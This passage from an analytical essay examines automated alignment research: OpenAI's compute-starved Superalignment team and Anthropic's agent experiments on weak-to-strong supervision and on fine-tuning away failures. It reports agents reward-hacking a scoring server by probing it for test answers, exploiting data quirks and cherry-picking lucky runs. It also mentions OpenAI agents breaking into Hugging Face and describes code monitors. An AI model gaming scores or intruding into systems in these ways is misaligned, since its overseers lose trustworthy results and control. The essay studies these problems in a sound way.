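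These sources were anonymous, and at least some of them probably sympathized with the team. Some hid their names because they feared for their jobs, others because they feared for their shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The sources agreed on the main point, and Leike had said something similar under his own name. Neither OpenAI nor McGrew nor Murati replied to Fortune's questions. I would be surprised if the team had received anything like 20 percent.

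It is less clear that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, the company still had three years to deliver it. But this defense depends on the interpretation of the pledge that was least useful to the team, and OpenAI did not make this argument to Fortune.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five of them said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman and soon had to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work at OpenAI, and the team lost the only member with enough political standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, since a shortage that began early could still get worse. But the timing affects what one can learn from the case. If the shortage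 came mainly from the boardroom fight, it was partly bad luck. If it came first, then even Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, could not get the team what it wanted, and safety teams at other companies should expect the same difficulty.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop between testing and development. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. In Kahn's account, the reply did not address how much compute the team had received.

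Altman and Sutskever later testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which began in Oakland in April 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility. The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the team's share of the chips was at most a side issue.

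### Which input was scarce

A refused request does not prove that compute was the team's bottleneck, because almost any research team will ask for more chips if it doesn't have to pay for them. Nobody measured whether a little more compute would have helped the team more than a little more staff.

The team's size is some indirect evidence. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2023 that about 7 people at OpenAI were working on aligning superhuman systems. When the team dissolved, it still had about 25 people after some departures. The two figures may not count quite the same jobs, but the staff had probably grown several times over in about a year. OpenAI had hired outside researchers, moved others over from elsewhere in the company, and invited machine-learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on alignment. Over the same period, the people closest to the team complained about a shortage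 of chips. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did finish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

In the production function from the previous section, with equal weights on labor and compute and an elasticity of 0.5, growing the staff from 7 to 25 without adding compute makes labor about 3.6 times as large but raises output by only 56 percent. After that, one percent more compute adds nearly 0.8 percent to output, while one percent more labor adds about 0.2 percent. The weights and the elasticity are invented, and the team's compute surely changed over the year, but the example shows how a hiring drive could shift a team's main shortage from people to chips.

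The compute shortage that directly limited the Superalignment team's research was also a result of how OpenAI allocated its compute. The company had a great deal by the standards of the time, but its executives decided to use it for other things, and the team lacked the authority to get more. The executives had attractive alternatives. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023, around the time the company announced Superalignment, OpenAI's researchers saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up reasoning models. Kahn does not report why the executives refused the team's requests, but every chip the team received was unavailable to a project like that.

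The team's trouble getting compute is a problem for the original argument. Leike had told Filan that once AI could do the work, more research would require only more GPUs. Automation would then replace the need for more people with a need for more chips, which the team could not get. If the team had had a thousand automated researchers in early 2024, running them and their experiments would have drawn on the same quarterly compute budget. They could have planned experiments more carefully or worked on theory, but the team would still have needed approval for flex compute.

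The case shows that a company can name alignment as one of its most important problems, hire capable people to solve it, and still give them too few chips for what they want to try. It doesn't show how good an automated alignment researcher would be, because neither OpenAI nor anyone else had built one by May 2024, and people did the team's research. It also doesn't show whether AI-assisted checking would have kept up, since there was no large volume of automated research to check. A defender of the plan can fairly say that OpenAI abandoned it before anyone could find out whether it worked.

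The result may not carry over to other groups. A team inside a leading AI company is unusually well placed to recruit, and 25 people was a large group for such a small field. An outside nonprofit might be short of people, money and access to models. A group working mainly on theory would gain little from more chips.

### OpenAI after Superalignment

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team. He has come to see the larger problem more incrementally, and told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve.

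OpenAI kept the goal of building an automated researcher but no longer limits it to alignment. In October 2025 it set a target of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Alongside the target, Pachocki presented a safety plan, which The Decoder describes as having five layers: the AI system's values, its goals, its reliability, its resistance to attack, and the safety of the wider system around it. One new line of research would leave parts of a model's written reasoning unsupervised during training, so that the reasoning reflects the model's thinking more accurately.

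This partly reverses the order of the 2023 plan, in which Superalignment was supposed to build an AI researcher for alignment first and then use it to make later systems safe. A general AI researcher can also do alignment work, but it can just as easily help make the next model more capable. Somebody has to decide how to divide its work between the two, and the same kind of decision went against the Superalignment team.

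Oversight from outside the research staff has grown since then. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asks the public to judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

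In November 2026 OpenAI also gave four outside organizations what it calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run.
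- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

All four organizations already had skilled staff. They gained access to unfinished models, source code, training data and the engineers responsible, which only OpenAI could give them. OpenAI agreed to this after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and after it had accepted independent assessments under an accord with the White House. The week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet, but it closely resembles Leike's 2024 complaint.

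At the end of November, Altman and Brockman went further, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The 2023 plan had aimed to align systems much smarter than people. Limiting that gap in capability would make the problem smaller and might give human and automated researchers more time, but it would require authority over development that no alignment team has had.

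### Institutional capacity and the critical period

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. Its abstract criticizes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which is close to the strong claim and assumes that AI capability is what limits the research. The paper's argument is general, but it fits OpenAI's experience well.

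The abstract states this thesis in general terms. The Superalignment team's experience suggests what such barriers might look like in practice: a budget committee can refuse chips, an ally can lose influence, and a company can end a program before it produces anything. More intelligent research agents would not directly remove any of these barriers.

The paper also disputes a forecast that some researchers have drawn from the big claim, which is that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The forecast follows from fast growth. If output doubles every *d* months, the most recent *T* months contain a share 1 − 2^(−*T*/*d*) of all the work ever done. With a doubling time of four months, the last year contains 87.5 percent of the total and the last six months about 65 percent. If output instead grew by 21 percent a year, like the number of technical safety researchers,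 the last year would contain only about 17 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the institutional objection. Suppose every useful result also needs something an organization must provide, such as chips, access to an unreleased model, or a decision to act. If the supply of those things grows by only 21 percent a year, useful output cannot grow faster for long, however quickly the agents improve. During the critical period, the agents would then produce many drafts but not much more usable alignment research than the year before.

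Those who expect a critical period can reasonably reply that if AI systems come to do all of AI research, every improvement in training or algorithms will increase the number and quality of the researchers available to find the next one. Christiano thinks that full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects the resulting intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability, in 2027. If something like this happens, most of the AI labor available before superintelligence will arrive just before it. Institutions may waste much of that labor, but even a small fraction could exceed all the work people did in the preceding decades.

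People can also sometimes remove institutional barriers more quickly than they can fix a shortage of experts. Training a thousand alignment researchers takes years, but a chief executive could move a fifth of a company's chips to alignment in a day. AI labor might help with the institutional barriers too. Carlsmith treats automated alignment research as one part of "AI for AI safety", his term for the broader project of using AI labor to improve civilization's capacity to handle the alignment problem. For instance, agents could prepare the evidence a board needs before it can decide to delay a release.

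I find this reply convincing about timing but much less convincing about quick decisions. The Superalignment team failed to get its compute in quarterly budget rounds, and a critical period of 6 to 12 months contains only two to four of those. Executives would also have more reason to refuse than in 2023, because a chip that runs an automated AI researcher would be worth far more to capabilities work. After the break-in that summer, OpenAI took until November to sign its agreements with outside evaluators, and those agreements cover only a first phase. A laboratory that expects most alignment work to happen within a few months would do better to decide beforehand how much compute that work will get, who can inspect the models, and who can stop a release.

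## An experiment with AI agents on weak-to-strong supervision

The Superalignment team left behind a research problem on which progress can be scored. People may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, but nobody can study that situation directly yet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model trains on the judgments of a weaker one that stands in for the human supervisor. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, including Leike, published an experiment in which they gave this problem to nine AI agents and compared the results with those of two people.

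### The problem and its score

A strong model trained on a weak teacher's labels can learn to copy the teacher, mistakes included, because the training rewards agreement. But it may have already learned a good deal about the task from its earlier training on text, in which case the labels only need to show it which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably learned something about how to tell whether the code does what the user asked for. Burns and colleagues wanted to draw out that knowledge.

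Their procedure trains three models. A small model trains on correct answers and becomes the weak teacher. The teacher then labels new examples, and a strong model trains on those labels. A second copy of the strong model trains on the correct answers instead, and its score is the ceiling, the best the strong model can be expected to do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the first strong model covers:

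PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of a test right, the ceiling is 80 percent, and the strong model reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels, PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the strong model's score. PGR is negative if the strong model does worse than the teacher.

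PGR doesn't show how large the gap was. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, but if the ceiling were 65 percent, the same point would change it by 0.2. A narrow gap therefore makes the score noisier.

Measuring PGR requires the correct answers, which people will not have when they supervise a superhuman model. In an experiment the answers exist, so a computer can score a new method without human judgment. Burns and colleagues counted this as an advantage because it gave them fast feedback. It also makes the search for better methods a well-defined task that is natural to give to AI agents.

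### OpenAI's results in 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. When GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions. The figure rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers added a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the weaker model.

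Results were much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer, where the strong model usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap. On chess puzzles, the method worked when teacher and student were close in size and mostly failed when they were far apart. Using a chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next, helped on chess but not on the preference task. This is a small-scale version of the chain that automated alignment is supposed to follow, and it helped on only one of the three kinds of task.

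It is somewhat puzzling that a student can outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes complementary knowledge as an explanation: the teacher has learned the task, the student has broader knowledge, and the two make different mistakes. A student with 60 percent accuracy can then learn from a teacher with 70 percent accuracy and reach 75 percent.

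Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons the stand-in may be too easy. The strong models had been trained on a lot of text by people who perform at the level the experiment tries to draw out, whereas a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work in its training data. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy its human supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. A PGR of 1 on today's models would therefore not solve the problem of supervising superhuman models.

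### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, start from the claim that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers". They say they have far more promising directions than people to work on them, so working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer problems that need human judgment. They wanted to hand the well-specified problems to agents.

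They chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an openly available model with half a billion parameters, as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion, as the student. Each training run took less than two hours. They built three tasks with two possible answers per question: which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a math problem is right, and whether a piece of code is right. Each task had two held-out tests, one similar to the training data and one that was harder or came from other sources.

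For the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with tools for training models and the two researchers' code for the baseline methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code to shared storage. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. There was no limit on the number of submissions.

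After five more days, and a total of 800 hours of work across the nine agents, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The whole run cost about $18,000 in model usage and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods, some of which came from directions they had expected to fail.

| Method | How it works | PGR on the chat task |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Finds a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that separates good replies from bad, trusts the teacher more where the pattern agrees with it, then adjusts the model until its verdict no longer depends on which reply comes first | 0.93 |
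| EM posterior | Estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and corrects the labels with the strong model's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples where the teacher's label best fits the way the strong model already groups similar text | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the half of the examples the teacher is most sure of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
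| Epiplexity | Measures how much the model learns from each example and weakens the labels it learns least from | 0.62 |

Most of these are ordinary machine-learning ideas in new combinations. The researchers call overlap density "alien", but they could follow all the methods, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. That supports OpenAI's earlier assumption that reviewing research is easier than producing it, at least for research that comes with a score.

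### Starting points and workflows

The run that reached 0.97 had some human help. The researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of examples in the data. The directions were short and deliberately vague. In a second run, nine agents started without directions, soon converged on similar ideas, and made much less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts these agents' final score at almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.7.

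Wen and colleagues measured this convergence. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training or data filtering, and computed the Shannon entropy of the mix,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i at a given moment. If nine agents each pursue a different family, H is about 3.2 bits. If six of them choose self-training and the other three spread out, it falls to about 1.4, and if all nine choose the same family, it is zero. Without assigned directions the agents' entropy collapsed quickly, and with them it did not. This is the lack of variety that Trammell expects from copies of one model, and here a few short prompts went a long way toward fixing it.

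More detailed instructions made the agents' results worse. In one variant, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work in practice. In another variant, the agents had to follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a small test, run the full training, and analyze the results. This forced them into compute-heavy full runs before they knew whether an idea's main assumption was true. Agents that could choose their own steps first tested the assumption with an experiment that needed little compute. The researchers made these two comparisons during development and did not repeat them at full scale.

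### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, raising the score in ways that defeated its purpose. Some used accidental patterns in the data. On the math task, for instance, the most common answer to a problem is usually the right one, so an agent could ignore the teacher. Others found correct answers directly. On the coding task they ran the code, and elsewhere they changed a prediction, saw how the server's score moved, and worked out a few test answers that way. Still others trained the same method many times with different random starting values, kept the luckiest result, and built on it.

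None of the authors had predicted these hacks, although they had put substantial effort into making the tasks hard to game. When they patched one hack, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours. With any looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

The tests on different data didn't expose the problem either. On math and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the original data also scored well on the new data, presumably because it had the same patterns. Somebody therefore had to check how each method worked as well as its score. The researchers say they detected and disqualified those entries, and for the main run they used only the chat task, which was the hardest to game.

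Picking the luckiest run can inflate the headline number, and it is hard to distinguish from honest search. If a method's PGR varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.125 above the average. Luck of that size could easily decide which of two good methods scores higher, but it can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents could query the test without limit, so Wen and colleagues concede that it had in effect become a validation set (data used to tune a method). They recommend trying such methods on entirely new data.

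### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

The researchers moved two of the agents' leading methods from the chat task to math and coding. They could retune each method's settings but not change the method itself. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on math but made the strong model worse on coding. That method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much worse for code.

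The math result is the best evidence that the agents found a method that really works, because the method was developed on a different task and couldn't have exploited quirks of the math data. The coding results suggest that a method's success may depend on what the strong model already knows.

The researchers also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The half-point improvement in score was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers may therefore never have tested the method that scored 0.97 at that scale.

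They attribute the failure to the method's starting point, the strong model's own judgment of which of two replies is better. On production data, this judgment was too weak a signal to correct many labels. They had prompted the model to answer with only a single letter, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better.

This was one attempt with one method, so it provides little evidence about what agents could do working directly on large models. Wen and colleagues note that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models and might do better on more capable ones. But agents could try hundreds of ideas for $18,000 only because the models were tiny, and compute would presumably become scarce much sooner at production scale. Success would also be harder to define there, since a method has to run efficiently on the company's hardware and fit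 its existing systems.

### How much the comparison shows

The human baseline is weak in several ways. Two people are too few to show how much researchers differ. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the people's code. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. They presumably also ran far fewer experiments.

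One of the agents' simpler methods, the MDL curriculum, gives another reason to think the human baseline was weak. It trains first on the labels the teacher assigns with high confidence and then on the rest. The first stage is nearly the same as training on confident labels, which was one of the four methods that people tuned. Either the second stage adds a lot, or more thorough tuning would have raised the human score well above 0.23.

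The LessWrong post *takes on automating alignment* argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. This may well be true, and it would be a nearly decisive objection to the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 is a better researcher than a person. But the labor bottleneck claim only needs agents that can run many more experiments than people would ever have time for, at a price a laboratory is willing to pay, so the 800 hours are part of the result. The post is still optimistic about the approach, and recommends turning more alignment problems into scored tasks while keeping some of the test data out of the agents' reach.

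The choice of problem limits the result more than the small baseline does. Anthropic's researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and they say that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. The small models also needed little compute. With neither measurement nor compute as a constraint, skilled labor was almost bound to be the bottleneck, and adding a lot of it raised the score a lot. The study shows that AI can supply this kind of labor, but not how often labor is the main constraint in alignment research.

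No independent group seems to have replicated the study, although its code and data are public. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, later used a larger human baseline of 28 researchers on different problems, but two of the three co-wrote the first study.

### Whether volume can replace taste

Anthropic draws two conclusions that go beyond the score. One is about research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. Current models are often said to lack it, but the company suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for this. Wen and colleagues go a bit further and ask whether researchers need taste at all, or just diverse ideas, if all that matters is how the chosen directions turn out. They point out that an elegant-sounding method, such as estimating the probability that each label is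 correct, may still work less well than a plainer one.

The agents' success in directions that the authors had written off is decent evidence for this view, because it shows that experts' taste is fallible and that quick trials can correct it. But running many trials can replace taste only when the trials are quick and reliable. If one idea in 50 works, a researcher without taste needs 50 attempts on average. That is feasible when an attempt takes two hours on a small model, but not when each one requires a new frontier model.

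Unreliable checks are a subtler problem. Suppose that agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which one in 50 is good, and that the check passes every good idea and 5 percent of the bad ones. Then 20 good ideas and 49 bad ones pass, so fewer than a third of the ideas that pass are good. If better taste raised the share of good ideas to one in five, 200 good ideas and 40 bad ones would pass, and five out of six would be good. Better taste therefore saves effort and also makes the results that pass more trustworthy, while simply producing more ideas does not make them more trustworthy.

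The experiment also relied on some human taste, because people chose the starting directions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, calls this the only meaningful human role and thinks the real question is when machines will be able to propose their own directions effectively. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer, and he understates the human role, since people also chose the problem, built the tasks and threw out the entries that involved cheating.

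Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research where no score was available. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to separate agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in Anthropic's study. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

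Both runs used less than half of the model budget, so the agents could have done more work. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

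Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Still, agents behaved very differently when they had a score to improve. Anthropic's agents had one and kept searching until they had closed almost the whole gap. The agents without one stopped early, with work that did not meet even their own standard.

### Whether evaluation becomes the bottleneck

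Wen and colleagues' other conclusion is that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. Researchers would have to design tests, with the right data and models, on which agents can make steady progress without overfitting (learning to score well on the test without solving the underlying problem).

Their own experience supports this. Experts in the field built three tasks and tried hard to protect them, but the agents found ways to get around the purpose of two of them. The $18,000 covers the agents' work but not the time people spent building the tasks and inspecting the entries. Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as an example of the early stage of automation they describe, in which people still judge what the agents' results mean.

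However, the study didn't measure this bottleneck, which would have required varying the effort put into evaluation and seeing how much more usable research came out. The researchers instead varied the direction given to the agents. With the same number of agents, a few vague prompts raised the final PGR from a little under 0.7 to 0.97, so the choice of direction was still limiting the agents even on a problem where results could be scored perfectly.

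The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also casts doubt on the inference. Their agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction. More evaluation would hardly have helped them, because they didn't know how to use the criticism they already had. On open-ended questions, then, agents may still be short of good ideas and good decisions as well as good tests.

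Agents may also learn to do more of the evaluation, which is partly why Anthropic's researchers chose weak-to-strong supervision. If agents discovered a method that worked across many fields, people could use it to train other agents on fuzzy tasks, such as judging how well Claude scopes a research project. Human judgments would replace the weak teacher's. The method would have to be very reliable, because research proposals have no correct answers from which to compute a PGR. The best method so far recovered 94 percent of the gap on math but less than half on coding.

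## Experiments with AI agents on known alignment failures

Much of the alignment work at AI companies consists of retraining models to fix faults that someone has noticed, such as flattering users or leaking private information. Many of these faults have public benchmarks, so an AI agent can check whether its fix worked. In 2026, AI agents worked on such fixes in two projects from Anthropic's fellowship program.

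### A3, an agent for safety fine-tuning

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tunes a model to remove one specified fault. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. People usually remove such a fault by identifying the problem, deciding what the model should do instead, building a dataset and training on it, often repeating the process several times. A3 starts from a single example of the bad behavior.

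An agent first guesses why the example made the model fail and describes a category of queries that should have the same effect. It writes 20 harmful queries for each category and 20 harmless ones that look similar. Before proposing another category, it checks how often the model failed on the earlier ones. Ten rounds of five or six categories yield 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries and as many harmless ones. The system sets aside about a tenth of the categories, chosen to differ from the rest, for testing.

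A second agent then trains the model on a mixture of harmful queries, harmless queries and ordinary training data, looks at the results, and adjusts the mixture and the training settings. It repeats this 30 times. It aims for a failure rate below 5 percent and a drop of at most 1 percent on tests of general ability, with as few mistakes as possible on the harmless queries.

Zhang and colleagues tried this mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. They targeted sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), taking sides on political topics, and falling for nested jailbreaks (several tricks, one inside another, that get a model to answer harmful requests). A3 did better than fixed training mixtures with hand-tuned settings. On the nested jailbreaks, the researchers also tried generating ten times as many queries as they needed and training on the tenth that misled the model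 most. The model's failure rate on the categories set aside was still 12.7 percent, well above the goal.

For sycophancy, the A3-trained model failed on 5.3 percent of the queries in the set-aside categories. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, the rate fell only from 68 to 42 percent. The two tests measure different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an agent that writes its own test can easily leave out forms of the fault it hasn't considered. On an outside test of political neutrality, the score rose from 45.7 to 70.4 percent. General ability hardly changed in either case.

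A3 achieved much less on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where sycophancy fell by just over two percentage points. Llama quickly lost general skills during training, so the agent made ordinary data 85 percent of the training mixture to protect them. The hand-tuned settings that had worked for Qwen cut Llama's score on one general test from 46 to 12 percent. Somebody has to redo this tuning for every model, and such tedious work is a good use of an agent.

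A3 carries out the work but contributes few new ideas, because its designers had already settled on ordinary supervised fine-tuning and left the agent to choose the data and settings.

### Ten failures with five agents on each

Five months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents choose the training method as well. Their study and the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision both start from the view that human researcher time limits progress, because people have to propose a fix, run it, and check that it also works elsewhere and doesn't damage the model.

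The researchers picked ten failures and paired each with an open model of two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. The table shows how far the agents' best method closed the gap to a perfect benchmark score, and the size of the larger model on which the researchers later tried a leading method.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Size of larger test model |
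|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2x |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5x |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2x |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% | 1.8x |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2x |
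| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7x |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7x |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 40% | 2.7x |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2x |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% | 2x |

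Work on each failure began with four "librarian" agents, which searched the literature and wrote up existing methods as recipes that another agent could follow. Five researcher agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. They repeated the same steps each time:

1. The agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, searches the web, and picks a method.
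2. It writes a short paper that explains the method and why it should work. The system freezes this text before anyone sees a result, so the agent can't change its reasoning afterwards to fit the outcome.
3. One monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or on text from the agent itself, a frontier model or any larger model. A second monitor rejects the method if the code and the paper disagree.
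4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to read.

The ban on copying from stronger models keeps the task relevant to the larger problem. Claude Opus 4.8 could probably have improved a small model a good deal by writing example answers for it, but no stronger model will exist to do this for the most capable AI system. The agents also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, which ruled out the trick that agents had used to work out test answers in the April experiment.

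### The score and the check on general ability

The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the gap closed, c. It works like PGR in the April experiment, except that the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score of 1. With n benchmarks, the overall score is the geometric mean,

(c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ)^(1/n).

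Suppose an untrained model scores 0.5 on each of three benchmarks. One method raises the first two scores to 0.9 and leaves the third at 0.5, so it closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 of the gap to 1.0. The ordinary average of these shares is 0.53, but their geometric mean is zero because one share is zero. If the method raises the third benchmark to 0.55, the shares are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and the geometric mean is 0.4. A method that raises all three benchmarks to 0.75 scores higher, at 0.5. An agent therefore can't do well by overfitting to one benchmark and ignoring the others.

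The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But with 200 to 300 questions per test, it usually disqualified a method only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop could be chance on its own, but if training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The methods that improved safety therefore probably also reduced some general ability.

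### Held-out tests and simulated audits

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. On all ten of these benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied a leading method to models with up to 4.7 times as many parameters.

The held-out benchmarks could have differed more from the ones the agents could see. The researchers required each one to test the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks. They considered lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie different problems, for example, so they did not expect a fix for the first to work on the second. For a few failures, the held-out test was another part of a benchmark the agents were already optimizing.

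A more demanding test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the bad behavior in a conversation of one, three or five turns with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, for both the small and the larger models. These ratings are the best evidence in the main experiment that the methods changed the models' behavior, because nobody had used the ratings to select the methods. However, the auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they might share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

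The researchers also audited weaker methods from the leaderboard for two of the failures. Lower ratings are safer.

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard made the models much safer than those at the bottom did, but the top methods were almost no better than the middle ones. If this pattern holds more generally, extra agent labor on the same benchmarks eventually raises the score without improving how the model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues leave this question open because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The benchmarks may offer no further guidance on improving safety, the small models may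 be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them, or the returns may be shrinking gradually rather than stopping.

The deception figures also show that benchmark and audit results can differ widely. The winning method closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the audit rating from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28 percent of the way to the safest possible rating.

### How much the choice of benchmarks mattered

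To find out why the methods generalized, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

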